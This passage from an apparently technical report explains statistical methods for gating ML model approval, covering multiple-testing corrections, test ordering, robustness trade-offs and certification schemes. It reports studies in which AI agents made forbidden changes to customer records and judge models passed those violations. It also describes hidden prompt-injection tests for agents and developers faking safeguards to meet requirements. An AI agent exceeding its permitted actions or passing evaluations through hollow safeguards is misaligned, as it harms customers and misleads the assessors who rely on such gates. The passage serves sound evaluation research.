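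Let α now stand for the highest acceptable chance of a false pass. If a model must pass all four gates in a scheme, the tester doesn't need to make each gate stricter than α to allow for the four chances of error.

An inadequate model violates at least one requirement. To be approved, it must pass the test for that requirement, which happens with probability at most α. The other tests cannot raise the probability of approval, so it is at most α regardless of how many tests there are or how they depend on one another.

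Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, because a model is unacceptable if it misses any requirement (a union) and approved only if it passes every test (an intersection). Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed the method for products that must meet several standards at once, and showed that the highest risk of accepting an unacceptable product is exactly the chosen level. The risk is highest for a model that just misses one requirement and easily meets the rest, because only one test is likely to reject it. A model that just misses all four requirements would have to pass four tests by chance, which for independent tests at 5% happens once in 160,000 attempts.

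Drug regulators rely on the same reasoning when they approve generics. In the United States, the maker has to show that the generic's average level in the body is between 80% and 125% of the original drug's. The lower and upper limits are each tested at the 5% level, with no correction for running two tests. This is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages lies inside the range. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, warn against treating this match between 5% tests and 90% intervals as a general rule.

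This method differs from the similarly named union-intersection test, in which a single pass is enough for the overall claim. Berger explains in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) that the individual tests must then use a significance level below α, or the overall error rate will exceed α. The same applies when a maker runs four tests on a classifier and advertises whichever one it passes.

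Dividing α among gates that must all be passed is a mistake because it makes acceptable models more likely to be rejected. With α/4, or 1.25%, for each of four gates, the zero-failure test for a 1% limit needs 437 photographs instead of 299. A model that fails 0.2% of the time on every test would then pass all four independent gates only 3% of the time, compared with 9% before. The worst-case chance of a false approval would fall below 5%, but the maker had already accepted a 5% chance.

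### Stopping at the first failure

An intersection-union test supports only one claim, that the model meets every requirement. If the model passes only some of the tests, it supports no claim. A carmaker might still want a certificate covering clean photographs and bad weather for a classifier that failed on stickers. But if the tester runs four independent tests at the 5% level and certifies each requirement whose test the model passes, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 18.5%.

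Fixed-sequence testing allows such partial certificates. The tester sets the order in advance, runs each test at the full level α, and stops at the first one that the model does not pass. The chance of any false pass along the way is still at most α, for the following reason:

1. If the model meets every requirement, no pass can be false.
2. Otherwise, find the earliest requirement in the order that the model does not meet, and call it j. Any passes before j are correct.
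3. The tester can reach the tests after j only if the model passes test j. A false pass anywhere in the sequence therefore requires a false pass on j.
4. Test j runs at level α, so this happens with probability at most α.

The tester doesn't need to know which requirement is j, because the proof works for every possible j. The tests may also depend on one another in any way, as Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*.

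Clinical trials use this procedure for their endpoints, the outcomes researchers use to judge a drug. A trial of a heart drug might list deaths first, hospital admissions second and quality of life third, and test each at 5%. If the drug shows no significant effect on admissions, the researchers cannot claim an effect on quality of life, however strong that result looks. They can still publish the quality-of-life result as exploratory, much as a maker can still measure the speed of a classifier that has failed the sticker test.

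The Bonferroni correction, the older way to support several separate claims, divides α equally among the tests. With four tests, each runs at α/4, so the chances of a false pass add up to at most α. The tests can run in any order, and failing one has no effect on the others.

Suppose the sign classifier's four tests give p-values of 0.010 for clean accuracy, 0.030 for bad weather, 0.200 for tampering and 0.004 for response time. Each p-value limits the probability of a result at least this good from a model that misses the requirement. With α = 5%:

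| Method | Level of each test | Tests passed | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection-union | 5% | Three of four, so no approval | The model meets all four requirements |
| Fixed sequence | 5% until the first failure | Clean accuracy, bad weather | The model meets every requirement passed before the stop |
| Bonferroni | 1.25% | Clean accuracy, response time | The model meets every requirement passed, in any order |

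The fixed sequence certifies the weather result, which is too weak to pass under the Bonferroni correction, but it can't certify the excellent response time because that test comes after the failed tampering test. When a model passes all four tests at 5%, fixed-sequence and intersection-union testing both approve it. The order of the tests therefore doesn't affect an all-or-nothing approval, only which results can still be certified when a model fails a test.

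Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni without requiring the tests to be ordered in advance. It starts with the smallest p-value and divides α by the number of tests still undecided, so each success makes the next test slightly easier to pass. *StepCOPS* (2026) gives an example with 24 candidate policies for a language model, each with a proposed minimum level for its scores. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.00208 and certifies nine policies. Holm compares the tenth p-value, 0.00289, with 0.05/15, or 0.00333, and certifies that policy as well. The tenth policy has the highest certified minimum, so using Holm instead of Bonferroni changes which policy is selected.

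### Learn then Test

So far, we have considered one model tested against several requirements, but a developer may also test many versions of a model against a single requirement. For example, the sign classifier could withhold its answer when its confidence is below a threshold, and the developer could test many thresholds to find one at which no more than 1% of its answers are wrong. If even one threshold that doesn't meet this requirement passes by chance, the result is a false pass. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) calculates that 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of error, have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one error.

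Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, turn this choice into a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate settings and set the highest acceptable error rate, called the risk limit.
2. For each setting, start from the assumption that its true error rate exceeds the limit, and calculate a p-value from labelled data that played no part in training. PROSAC uses the same formula for this step.
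3. Apply a procedure that limits the chance of any false pass to α, such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing.
4. Choose any setting that passed.

The last step is useful for a gate-then-score scheme, which puts robustness first. The statistical guarantee on the gate covers all the certified settings at once, so the developer can pick the fastest or most accurate of them, even using the same data, without weakening the guarantee.

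In practice, the correction matters in some cases but not all. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of removing it. With five groups of questions, the share of trials that broke the risk limit stayed at zero. With 57 subjects, removing the correction raised that share from 0.6% to 14.0%, but the model was then answering fewer than 2% of the questions, so nobody would have deployed it in that form.

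Angelopoulos and colleagues found that fixed-sequence testing certified far more than Bonferroni in their experiments. Any order set in advance is valid, but with a poor one, testing may stop before it reaches the good settings. Some problems have a natural order, as in Kang and colleagues' study of ways to shrink the memory a language model uses to store intermediate results on a long text. They tested the mildest compression first, keeping 80% of the memory, and worked down to 20%. They counted a request as a failure if compression lowered the answer's quality by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

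With 1,200 requests and a limit of 5%, a setting could have at most 47 failures (3.9%) to pass. For one compression method on the Llama model, the sequence reached 75% on one benchmark. On the other benchmark, even the mildest setting failed, so the system kept the full memory. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that if the failure rate goes up and down along the list, stopping early may miss a later setting that would have passed.

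When no single order is obvious, the tester can divide α among several starting points in the list. A more flexible version, which Angelopoulos and colleagues take from Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch, arranges the tests in a graph. Each test starts with a share of α, and when the model passes a test, that test's share moves along the arrows to other tests. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which all of α starts on one test and moves along a single line.

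The sign classifier's tests could use such a graph. The maker assigns the full 5% to clean accuracy and, after it passes, splits that equally between bad weather and response time. Response time passes at 2.5% with a p-value of 0.004, and its share moves to bad weather, which then passes at 5% with 0.030. Tampering is then tested at 5% and fails with 0.200. The maker certifies three claims instead of two, and the chance of certifying any false claim is still at most 5%. The maker has to draw the graph's arrows before seeing the p-values.

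### Hospital alarms and an order that certified nothing

Monitors in intensive care often sound false alarms. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) uses a benchmark of 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, of which 71% were false. The system silences an alarm if a classifier gives it a low enough probability of being genuine. At most 5% of the silenced alarms must be genuine, with 95% confidence.

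An early version used fixed-sequence testing, starting with the lowest probability threshold, which silences only the alarms most likely to be false, and moving up. It certified nothing in any of 45 combinations of data split and risk limit. In 15 of 18 runs that Syed and Yasaei later examined, the lowest threshold silenced no alarms. With no data, the upper limit on the risk is 100%, so the first test fails and the sequence ends.

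After switching to Bonferroni over 59 thresholds, Syed and Yasaei certified 14 of 15 runs at the 5% limit and all 15 at a 10% limit. They also corrected several other faults in the program, so the two sets of results are not a controlled comparison, but the explanation for the zero does not depend on those faults. Starting from the highest threshold might not have helped either, because that threshold never passed the corrected test. They did not run the descending order at the full 5%, so its result is unknown.

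Adding candidates may turn up a better policy, but the Bonferroni correction then makes every candidate harder to certify. At the 5% limit, a single candidate can pass if it silences 59 alarms, none of them genuine. With 59 candidates it has to silence 138, and with 885 it has to silence 191. When Syed and Yasaei chose the policy on one part of the data and tested it on another, they certified 1 of 15 runs with a grid of 885 candidates and 7 with a grid of 30.

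Thresholds chosen by their observed error rate exceeded the 5% limit on new data in 10 of 15 runs. Thresholds chosen by an exact bound on the error rate exceeded it in 3 of 14 runs without a correction for the number of candidate thresholds, and in none of 14 with the correction.

### Language-model answers and an order that helped

Testing in a good order can also yield a certificate when a Bonferroni correction would not. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied rules for deciding whether a language model should give its answer to a mathematics problem or decline. Under a typical rule, the model solves the problem several more times and gives its original answer only if the new solutions agree with it. They considered 23 rules and required that at most 1.5% of the answers given be wrong.

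The data contained several answers to each problem, so one analysis kept a single randomly chosen answer per problem to avoid counting related answers as separate evidence. Lee and colleagues repeated the random choice 20 times for each of 15 ways of splitting the data, giving 300 cases. The Bonferroni correction certified no rule in any of them. Fixed-sequence testing certified a rule in 23 cases under one testing order and 22 under another. Both orders were based on how often each check agreed with right and wrong answers, measured on separate problems for one order and on a different benchmark for the other.

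The sample sizes explain most of this. With a Bonferroni correction for 23 rules, even a rule that makes no errors needs at least 406 answers to pass. The data covered 492 problems, and a rule that answered about 80% of them gave only 390 answers, so it could not have passed. At the full 5% significance level, 199 answers without an error are enough. With a stricter error limit of 0.5%, even an uncorrected test would need 598, more than the number of problems, and no testing order certified any rule.

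Success was still rare, at 23 of 300 cases, and the order of the tests cannot make up for much missing data. The sequences did better here than in the alarm study because they started with rules that had looked promising in earlier measurements, while the alarm sequence started with the most cautious setting, which had the least evidence behind it.

### What breaks the guarantees

These proofs all assume that the tester fixes the order before looking at the test data. Suppose a model just misses all four requirements, and the tester runs four independent tests at the 5% level and then puts the smallest p-value first. The sequence then begins with a false pass whenever any of the four tests gives one, which happens 18.5% of the time. Holm's procedure can order the tests by their results only because it uses stricter significance levels.

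The same applies to choosing the list of candidates. Syed and Yasaei report that picking the best grid on the data they used for certification would have certified 14 of 15 runs, but they attach no guarantee to that figure. Kang and colleagues warn that choosing among several finished sequences requires a further correction or new data.

Testers can look at the data when choosing how to run a test if they compensate with a stricter error level. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) presents a program that certifies which possible power-line failures a grid operator can skip in a detailed safety simulation. The program uses simulation results to choose which of eight sample sizes requires the least computation, and compensates by running its tests at one-eighth of the error level.

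Errors also add up when a developer resubmits. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate model, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and more than half after 14. Refusing all resubmissions would be unfair to developers who fix their models. The tester can instead halve the error level each time, starting at 2.5%, then 1.25% and 0.625%, so that the total chance of a false pass never exceeds 5%. For a 1% limit on the failure rate, with no failures allowed in the test, the first three attempts would need 368, 437 and 505 new photographs. Each further attempt would need about 69 more than the one before, which seems reasonable.

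The photographs have to be new because the calculation assumes the model did not adapt to them. Suppose a classifier misreads two of 299 signs, and its developer adds those two photographs to the training data. The next version may read all 299 correctly and be no better on the road. Keeping the photographs secret helps, but the developer can still use every published score to decide which changes to keep.

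Dependence within a sample can also make a test too lenient, even though dependence between tests is harmless in the proofs above. Suppose 300 video frames show only 60 different signs, and the classifier always gets all frames of a sign right or all of them wrong. The tester then has only 60 trials. If there are no failures, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 4.9%, but might report a limit of 1% by counting all 300 frames.

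Lee and colleagues measured a milder form of this. Their data had 4.74 answers per problem, with a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem. Counting each problem once raised the upper limits on the error rate by a factor of 1.26 to 2.58. For the rule that required three new solutions to agree, the limit rose from 0.47% to 1.20%, much closer to the 1.5% target but still under it.

Syed and Yasaei had 5,037 alarms from only 2,260 recordings, so some alarms shared a recording. When they checked their results by resampling whole recordings, none of the decisions changed. They call this a sensitivity check rather than a second guarantee, partly because the data do not identify patients, so two recordings may come from the same person. People collecting test photographs for a sign classifier can avoid this overlap by noting which physical sign each photograph shows and using each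 sign only once.

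## Choosing the order, the thresholds and the stopping point

When a model must pass every test, the order of the tests affects the resources used but not the verdict. A tester who stops at the first failure doesn't have to run the remaining tests.

### The cheapest order

Suppose 40% of models pass a 50-hour test and 90% pass a 10-hour test. Running the short test first seems sensible, but it takes longer on average:

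- long test first: 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 54 hours
- short test first: 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 hours

The short test rarely ends the testing, so most models go on to the long one anyway.

To find the general rule, let c be a test's cost and q the chance that a model fails it. Running A before B costs c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B on average, and running B before A costs c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A. The first is smaller when q_A c_B > q_B c_A, or

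> c_A / q_A < c_B / q_B

Swapping two neighbouring tests doesn't change the cost of the others, because the tester has already run the earlier ones and a model reaches the later ones only if it passes both. The tester can therefore find the lowest-cost order by swapping neighbours until the ratios rise along the whole list. Ünlüyurt's (2025) review, *Sequential testing problem*, gives this rule for independent tests. In the example, the ratios are about 83 for the long test and 100 for the short one.

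With invented costs and failure rates, the rule gives this order for the sign classifier's tests:

| Test | Hours | Share of models that fail | Hours divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Bad weather | 4 | 40% | 10 |
| Response time | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| Tampering | 40 | 70% | 57 |

The average cost is 20.2 hours per model. The maker's own order, with tampering before response time, costs 20.7 hours.

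The rule assumes that the tester knows the failure rates and that the results are independent. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) states the problem with the same assumptions. If the results depend on one another, finding the cheapest order is NP-complete, so no known fast method always finds it. Ünlüyurt reports a fast method that finds an order whose average cost is at most four times the minimum. Prerequisites can make the problem just as hard, but a fast exact method exists when each test has at most one direct prerequisite, as in the maker's line of four tests. Tests that share a set-up cost may be cheaper to run together.

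Some tests have to come before others for reasons of logic or safety, even when another order would cost less. A tester has to confirm that a converted model still gives the same answers as the original before timing it. A carmaker should test a model in simulation before letting it steer a car near people, even if road tests would find failures at lower cost.

The best order also depends on which claims the maker wants to certify. Under fixed-sequence testing, the quickest order would put tampering last, so a slow but tamper-resistant classifier could not get a certificate for its resistance. Avoiding this takes the maker half an hour per model, which is worthwhile.

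### Stopping at the first failure

All four tests take 46 hours, so running them in the fastest order and stopping at the first failure saves about 26 hours per model. But the developers don't learn how a model would have done on the remaining tests. Of 100 models with the failure rates above, 60 would stop before the tampering test, and 42 of those would have failed it. Their developers might spend weeks improving performance in the rain before learning that stickers also cause errors.

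A good compromise is to run the three short tests on every model and reserve the tampering test for models that pass all three. This takes 22.0 hours on average, less than two hours more than stopping at the first failure, and gives every developer at least three results.

When tests are quick, there is little reason to stop early. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) requires a robot-control program to meet five thresholds at once in simulated factory tasks. For example, the program must grasp at least 92% of objects and never collide with anything. Each of the 68 scenarios takes at most 15 seconds, so testing all of them takes about 17 minutes at most. Even the 30,000 runs that Kim used to map where a simple controller fails took under 14 hours on one workstation.

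A developer who sees only the first failure may also fix one metric and damage another. In *Sequential Strategic Screening*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) study people who adapt to a series of tests, such as job interviews, and their example also applies to models. Let x be the amount of training on signs with stickers and y the amount of extra training on clean photographs. Suppose a model passes the clean test if 4y − 3x ≥ 1 and the tampering test if x ≥ 1. The −3x term is there because sticker training lowers the model's clean accuracy. The developer starts with x = 0 and y = 0, and the effort of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new values.

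To pass both tests at once, the developer must move to x = 1 and y = 1, at a cost of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one at a time, the developer can raise y to 1/4 to pass the clean test, then raise x to 1 to pass the tampering test, for a total cost of 1.25. But the final model has 4y − 3x = −2, so it would now fail the clean test, and it never met both requirements at the same time. Cohen and colleagues prove that adapting to linear tests one at a time never costs more than meeting them all together, and can cost far less.

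The remedy is to require one unchanged version to pass every test, so that any change sends the model back to the first one. That prevents the false approval, but the developer could still alternate indefinitely between fixing clean accuracy and fixing resistance to tampering. A full report would show both results after each change.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The sticker training in this example lowered clean accuracy, and this also happens with real models. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple mathematical setting. To illustrate with road signs, a sign's shape might identify it 95% of the time, while many faint details together identify it 99% of the time. If an attacker can alter all the faint details, a robust classifier has to ignore them, which limits its accuracy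 to 95%. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists such useful but easily disturbed details among the main explanations for the conflict.

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that in standard image collections, pictures from different classes are at least some distance 2r apart. An attacker who changes a picture by less than r therefore leaves it closer to the original than to any picture of another class. In principle, a classifier could get every picture right before and after such an attack. The paper attributed the conflict to training methods, which produced models that did much better on their training pictures than on new ones.

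Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) support that side in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* with a proof about two-class problems. They compare the boundary that a robust classifier draws between the classes with the boundary that gives the fewest errors on undisturbed data. If the classifier may draw any boundary and the data meet certain conditions, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, where ε is the size of the attack. For smooth boundaries, the distance is at most a constant times ε. Earlier proofs of a conflict had restricted the classifier to straight boundaries.

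This result doesn't help much in choosing a model today. It limits the distance between boundaries, not the number of errors, and the version for a finite set of examples needs an enormous amount of data. With d inputs, the number of examples required grows roughly like 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5d and 3d. For ten inputs and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ examples, and even a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs.

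*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that earlier studies also found the conflict between accuracy and robustness with natural corruptions, although special training methods reduced it. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes the conflict as one of the most important flaws in training on attacked images. For the designer of a gate, the theoretical dispute matters less than the accuracy of the available robust models.

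### Which models an early robustness gate removes

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured that cost for 186 robust image models from a public leaderboard, comparing their clean accuracy with that of ordinary models. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Images and type of attack | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
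|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value changed by up to 8 of 255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total (Euclidean) change of up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), up to 8 of 255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, up to 4 of 255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost to robustness itself, although about half of its comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The column before it matters more to a buyer, because insisting on robustness means giving up the best ordinary model. The gap has been shrinking. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard.

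If a buyer of a CIFAR-10 classifier first requires 50% accuracy under attack, this gate would immediately remove the most accurate models, because ordinary training leaves a model with almost no accuracy under strong attacks (Gomes measured 0%). None of the 98 robust models in the first row has a clean accuracy above 95.3%, so if the second gate requires 96%, probably no model on either list would pass both. The buyer would then have no eligible models, as happened to Florez-Zela with the driver-monitoring models.

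Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly classifies 99.5% of clean images, so the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many errors on them. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all errors are equally bad, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of images are attacks. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, the robust model does less harm overall once about one image in 1,300 is an attack. A designer who puts robustness first should be able to defend such an estimate.

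Robustness and clean accuracy conflict less among models that are already robust. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, rely on the observation that, within one family of defences, more robust models tend to have higher clean accuracy. A clean-accuracy gate placed after the robustness gate may therefore remove few of the most robust models, as long as robust models can reach its threshold.

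### Weak classes behind a good average

The candidate sign classifier passed the weather test with 86%. If there are ten equally common types of sign, it could have scored 90% on nine of them and 50% on stop signs.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with an average robust accuracy of about 52%, but only 24.2% and 30.9% on its two hardest classes. Shah and colleagues scored the certified robustness of each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of them, and more robust models tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. A gate that selects for high average robustness may therefore also favor models that protect some classes much less than others.

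Better training can narrow the gaps. The training in the 2025 study improved its two hardest classes without lowering the average, and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports gains for easy and hard classes alike. A tester can also use the rule proposed by Shah and colleagues, that a model passes only if its weakest class reaches the threshold, but this needs more data. With 1,000 photographs and ten types of sign, each type has only 100, and a model that is equally good on all ten will probably fall several points short on one of them by chance.

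### How thresholds decided the levels in AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a gate's threshold matters. It gives each released version of an AI agent (a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks) from 0 to 7 "stripes". Language models acting as judges rate up to 40 capabilities, such as stopping after a set number of steps, from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then combine the ratings into a score out of 100, giving more credit for stronger evidence and more weight to serious risks.

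Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, but three gates cap the total:

| Limit | Requirement | Highest level after a failure | Releases whose level it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics gate | Documented purpose, working instructions for running the agent, clear tool descriptions and protected passwords, each rated at least 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Safety gate | Up to six safeguards, such as limits on consequential actions, each rated at least 2 | 1 | 20 |
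| Demonstration gate | Safety behaviours shown in actual runs | 2 | 1 |
| Score | 12.5 points per stripe | none | 1 |

The demonstration gate has further steps. The developer's own runs allow up to four stripes, tests that anyone can repeat or that the assessor carries out allow up to six, and only independent testing allows seven.

Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only code and documentation, which capped every agent at two stripes. On score alone, 19 would have earned three or four. With the gates, one agent received two stripes, 20 received one and nine received none. The nine got no stripes because the judges had not seen the files they needed, and the scheme reports the lower end of the possible range. Including these nine, 12 of the 30 levels were undetermined for this reason.

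Naik and colleagues then changed the rules and recalculated the levels from the same ratings:

| Change | Levels that changed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Safety threshold lowered from 2 to 1 | 13 |
| Basics threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 9 |
| Missing evidence ignored | 11 |
| Documentation alone no longer enough to pass a gate, except for the agent's purpose | 12 |
| Weights, evidence credits and other scoring settings varied at random, 2,000 times | at most 1 each time |

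Lowering the safety threshold by one point raised the number of agents with two stripes from one to 14. When the random trials also varied the gate thresholds, a median of 10 levels changed, and the safety threshold accounted for 61% of the variation in that number. The weights hardly mattered here, but they might matter more for agents with evidence from actual runs, since fewer of them would be stuck at a gate.

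### Near misses and who sets the threshold

Of the 30 agents, 13 fell short on exactly one safeguard and another 13 on two or more. Both groups fail the same gate, although an agent in the first group may need only a small repair. Three were software frameworks whose only shortfall was a safeguard that was included but switched off. A buyer who sees only the level would not know that changing one setting might fix the problem. The tester should therefore publish why each agent failed and by how much.

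A model can also narrowly miss a threshold because of measurement error. When one judge found that an agent failed to report its own errors properly, another judge agreed only 25% of the time, compared with 88% for failures to isolate the code that the agent runs. A refusal based on a single judge's rating of error reporting is therefore worth reviewing.

Narrow passes deserve the same suspicion. The sign classifier would have needed about 870 correct photographs instead of 860 to show with 95% confidence that its true robust accuracy is above 85%. If the tester requires that level of confidence, the candidate fails the weather test too, and a good model is more likely to be wrongly refused. A tester can offer a retest to models that score close to the threshold, but only under a rule set in advance and with the same precautions as for a resubmitted model. Lowering the threshold after seeing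 the results would defeat its purpose.

Naik and colleagues set their thresholds by their own judgement, without outside experts, and changed some rules after seeing the first results. Before they changed how missing evidence counts, no agent had zero stripes and four had two. They disclose this. They propose to calibrate the thresholds against independent judgements of harm and then check them on new agents.

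Choosing a threshold requires deciding how much failure is acceptable, then working out what test result would demonstrate it. The tester can work out the test result, but the acceptable level of failure should not be set by the developer, who gains from a low threshold, or by the tester alone, who does not bear the harm. Some certification schemes leave that decision to a public authority. Whoever makes it also needs to know how much accuracy the model would lose in meeting the threshold. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely report this.

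### Training to the gate

If no other result counts until a model passes the first test, developers will concentrate on passing it. This can produce real improvement, but it can also produce models that do well only on that test. For example, Gomes's model, which was trained on one-step attacks, had no defence against a many-step attack.

Kim reports a similar failure in robotics. GR00T N1.6, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, succeeded in 97.65% of trials on the LIBERO benchmark after additional training on the benchmark's official data, but in none of Kim's 68 factory scenarios. Memorization is not the only possible explanation, because the two tests use different simulators. Six other models also scored zero, and the way Kim's simulator presents the scene could be part of the cause. However, Kim cites another study in which models that had scored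 above 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero in the same simulator when the positions of the objects or the wording of the instructions changed. That study attributed the drop to memorized movements and layouts.

Developers can also meet the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose. Naik and colleagues give the examples of a step limit so high that it never applies, an approval step that approves everything by default, and documentation of safeguards that don't exist. Under their scheme, an agent gets credit for actual runs only if it is tested on at least 20 attacks that the developer has not seen, hidden in the material the agent reads. It must withstand all of them in each of at least five repetitions. The assessor also reruns a random sample of the developer's tests. None of the 30 agents reached this stage, so nobody knows yet how well these checks work.

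A developer cannot easily dispute a failure on hidden test photographs, and a new set may be harder or easier than the last one. The tester can release old sets once they are out of use, and can run a few earlier models on each new set to compare its difficulty with the last one's.

Training models to pass the gate also changes which order takes the least testing time. If developers improve until 80% of models pass the 50-hour test, its ratio of hours to failure rate rises from 83 to 250. The 10-hour test should then come first, which takes an average of 55 hours instead of 58. The tester should therefore recalculate the failure rates periodically and announce any new order before the next round of testing.

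### Errors in the gate itself

A gate can fail because of its own program. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests for an airline and a shop. The gates in this study acted during each conversation, not before release. One checked the evidence before the agent changed a customer's record, another returned rejected changes to the agent for correction, and the last ended the conversation if the problem remained.

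Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%), nearly all in the airline tasks. Adding gates did not significantly reduce this number. For one model in the shop tasks, 17 conversations went well without gates but went wrong with them, while only four improved. This difference was also not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Im traced two of the failures to the summary that the checking program received. The summary kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950, so the program rejected a legitimate change five times for lack of evidence and then blocked it. In the other, the summary omitted the messages in which the customer proved their identity. Im did not fix the fault and repeat the experiment, so how much it contributed to the overall result is unknown. Im concludes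 that gates are software and that their quality must also be measured.

AgentStripes had almost the same fault. Its judges received at most 90,000 characters per agent, and every missing rating in the gates concerned released material that the judges had not been given. When new judges saw the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but in a comparison where the files also changed, only 11 of 22 did.

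Consistent verdicts do not prove that a gate works. In Im's study, a language model that judged whether each conversation had gone well gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice. Yet it passed at least 10 of the 11 conversations in which human annotators had confirmed a forbidden change. A stronger model passed six. When given the airline's or shop's written policy, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed 40 of 55 correct conversations. A simple rule compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. It caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. The rule works only if somebody has specified in advance which tasks call for a change, and it can't detect a change with the wrong content.

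Before relying on a gate, the tester can check it by running cases whose correct verdict is already known. These should include good models as well as bad ones, since a gate that refuses everything would catch every bad model. They should also include awkward inputs, such as very long records. The arithmetic for testing models applies here too. If a gate stops every one of 299 independently chosen bad cases, the tester can be 95% confident that it would pass fewer than 1% of such cases.

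## Certification schemes proposed in the literature

So far, the maker of the sign classifier has chosen its own tests and thresholds. A certification scheme gives some of these choices to an outsider, or at least requires the maker to write them down before an assessor starts work. Researchers and inspection companies have proposed several such schemes for machine learning. Almost none explicitly requires a model to pass one metric before another counts, though some come close.

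### Technology readiness levels

NASA rates the maturity of its technology on a scale of readiness levels. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts this scale for machine learning. They changed it because they thought machine-learning teams rush to deployment, but the full spacecraft process would be overkill for them. Each level ends in a "gated review", and a project moves up only when the reviewers accept it.

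| Level | Work | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ideas and mathematics | Whether the reasoning is valid and possibly new or useful |
| 1 | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Scientific rigour |
| 2 | Trials in simulated conditions | Whether reproducible results support the earlier claims |
| 3 | Prototype software | Software practice, interfaces and version control |
| 4 | Trials on real data | Usefulness in a practical application, data quality, security and privacy |
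| 5 | A module of a larger application | Whether the team has completed the checks it planned at level 2 |

The head of the research team can review the work alone at level 0, and engineers join the panel at level 3. At level 6, the team brings the software up to product standard and checks how well the model performs when real data differ from the data used in development. The framework then covers deployment and monitoring in use.

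In this scheme, a model must pass each stage before moving to the next, but reviewers decide whether it passes, and no metric has a fixed threshold. The closest equivalent is the requirements document that the team writes at level 2, which includes steps for verifying each requirement. A team could require at least 85% robust accuracy in bad weather, or it could write something vaguer, and only its own reviewers would object. The explicit check for changed data comes late, after six reviews. That order is the opposite of putting robustness first, but it suits a research group, which would waste money by attacking a model that it may abandon next month.

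Projects can move back down the levels or pause. At level 2, part of a project may go on to a prototype while another part returns to basic research. Lavin and colleagues also find that teams commonly pause projects that have passed level 4, so a pass allows the next step but does not require it. They warn that teams without such a framework often skip level 5 and go straight from a promising model to a product.

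Under the framework's one firmly non-compensatory rule, a system takes the level of its lowest part. Suppose a sign-reading system has a classifier and a driver display at level 6, and a new module for cleaning up dark images at level 2. The system is at level 2, although the average of its parts is nearly 5. Replacing an old component with an experimental one therefore lowers the whole system's level, and a carmaker can't establish that level by testing only the classifier.

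Lavin and colleagues call their approach proven and illustrate it with projects in medical diagnostics, consumer computer vision, satellite imagery and particle physics. These examples can show that teams are able to follow the levels, but finding out whether the reviews prevent failures would require comparing similar projects with and without them.

### Six levels of AI robustness

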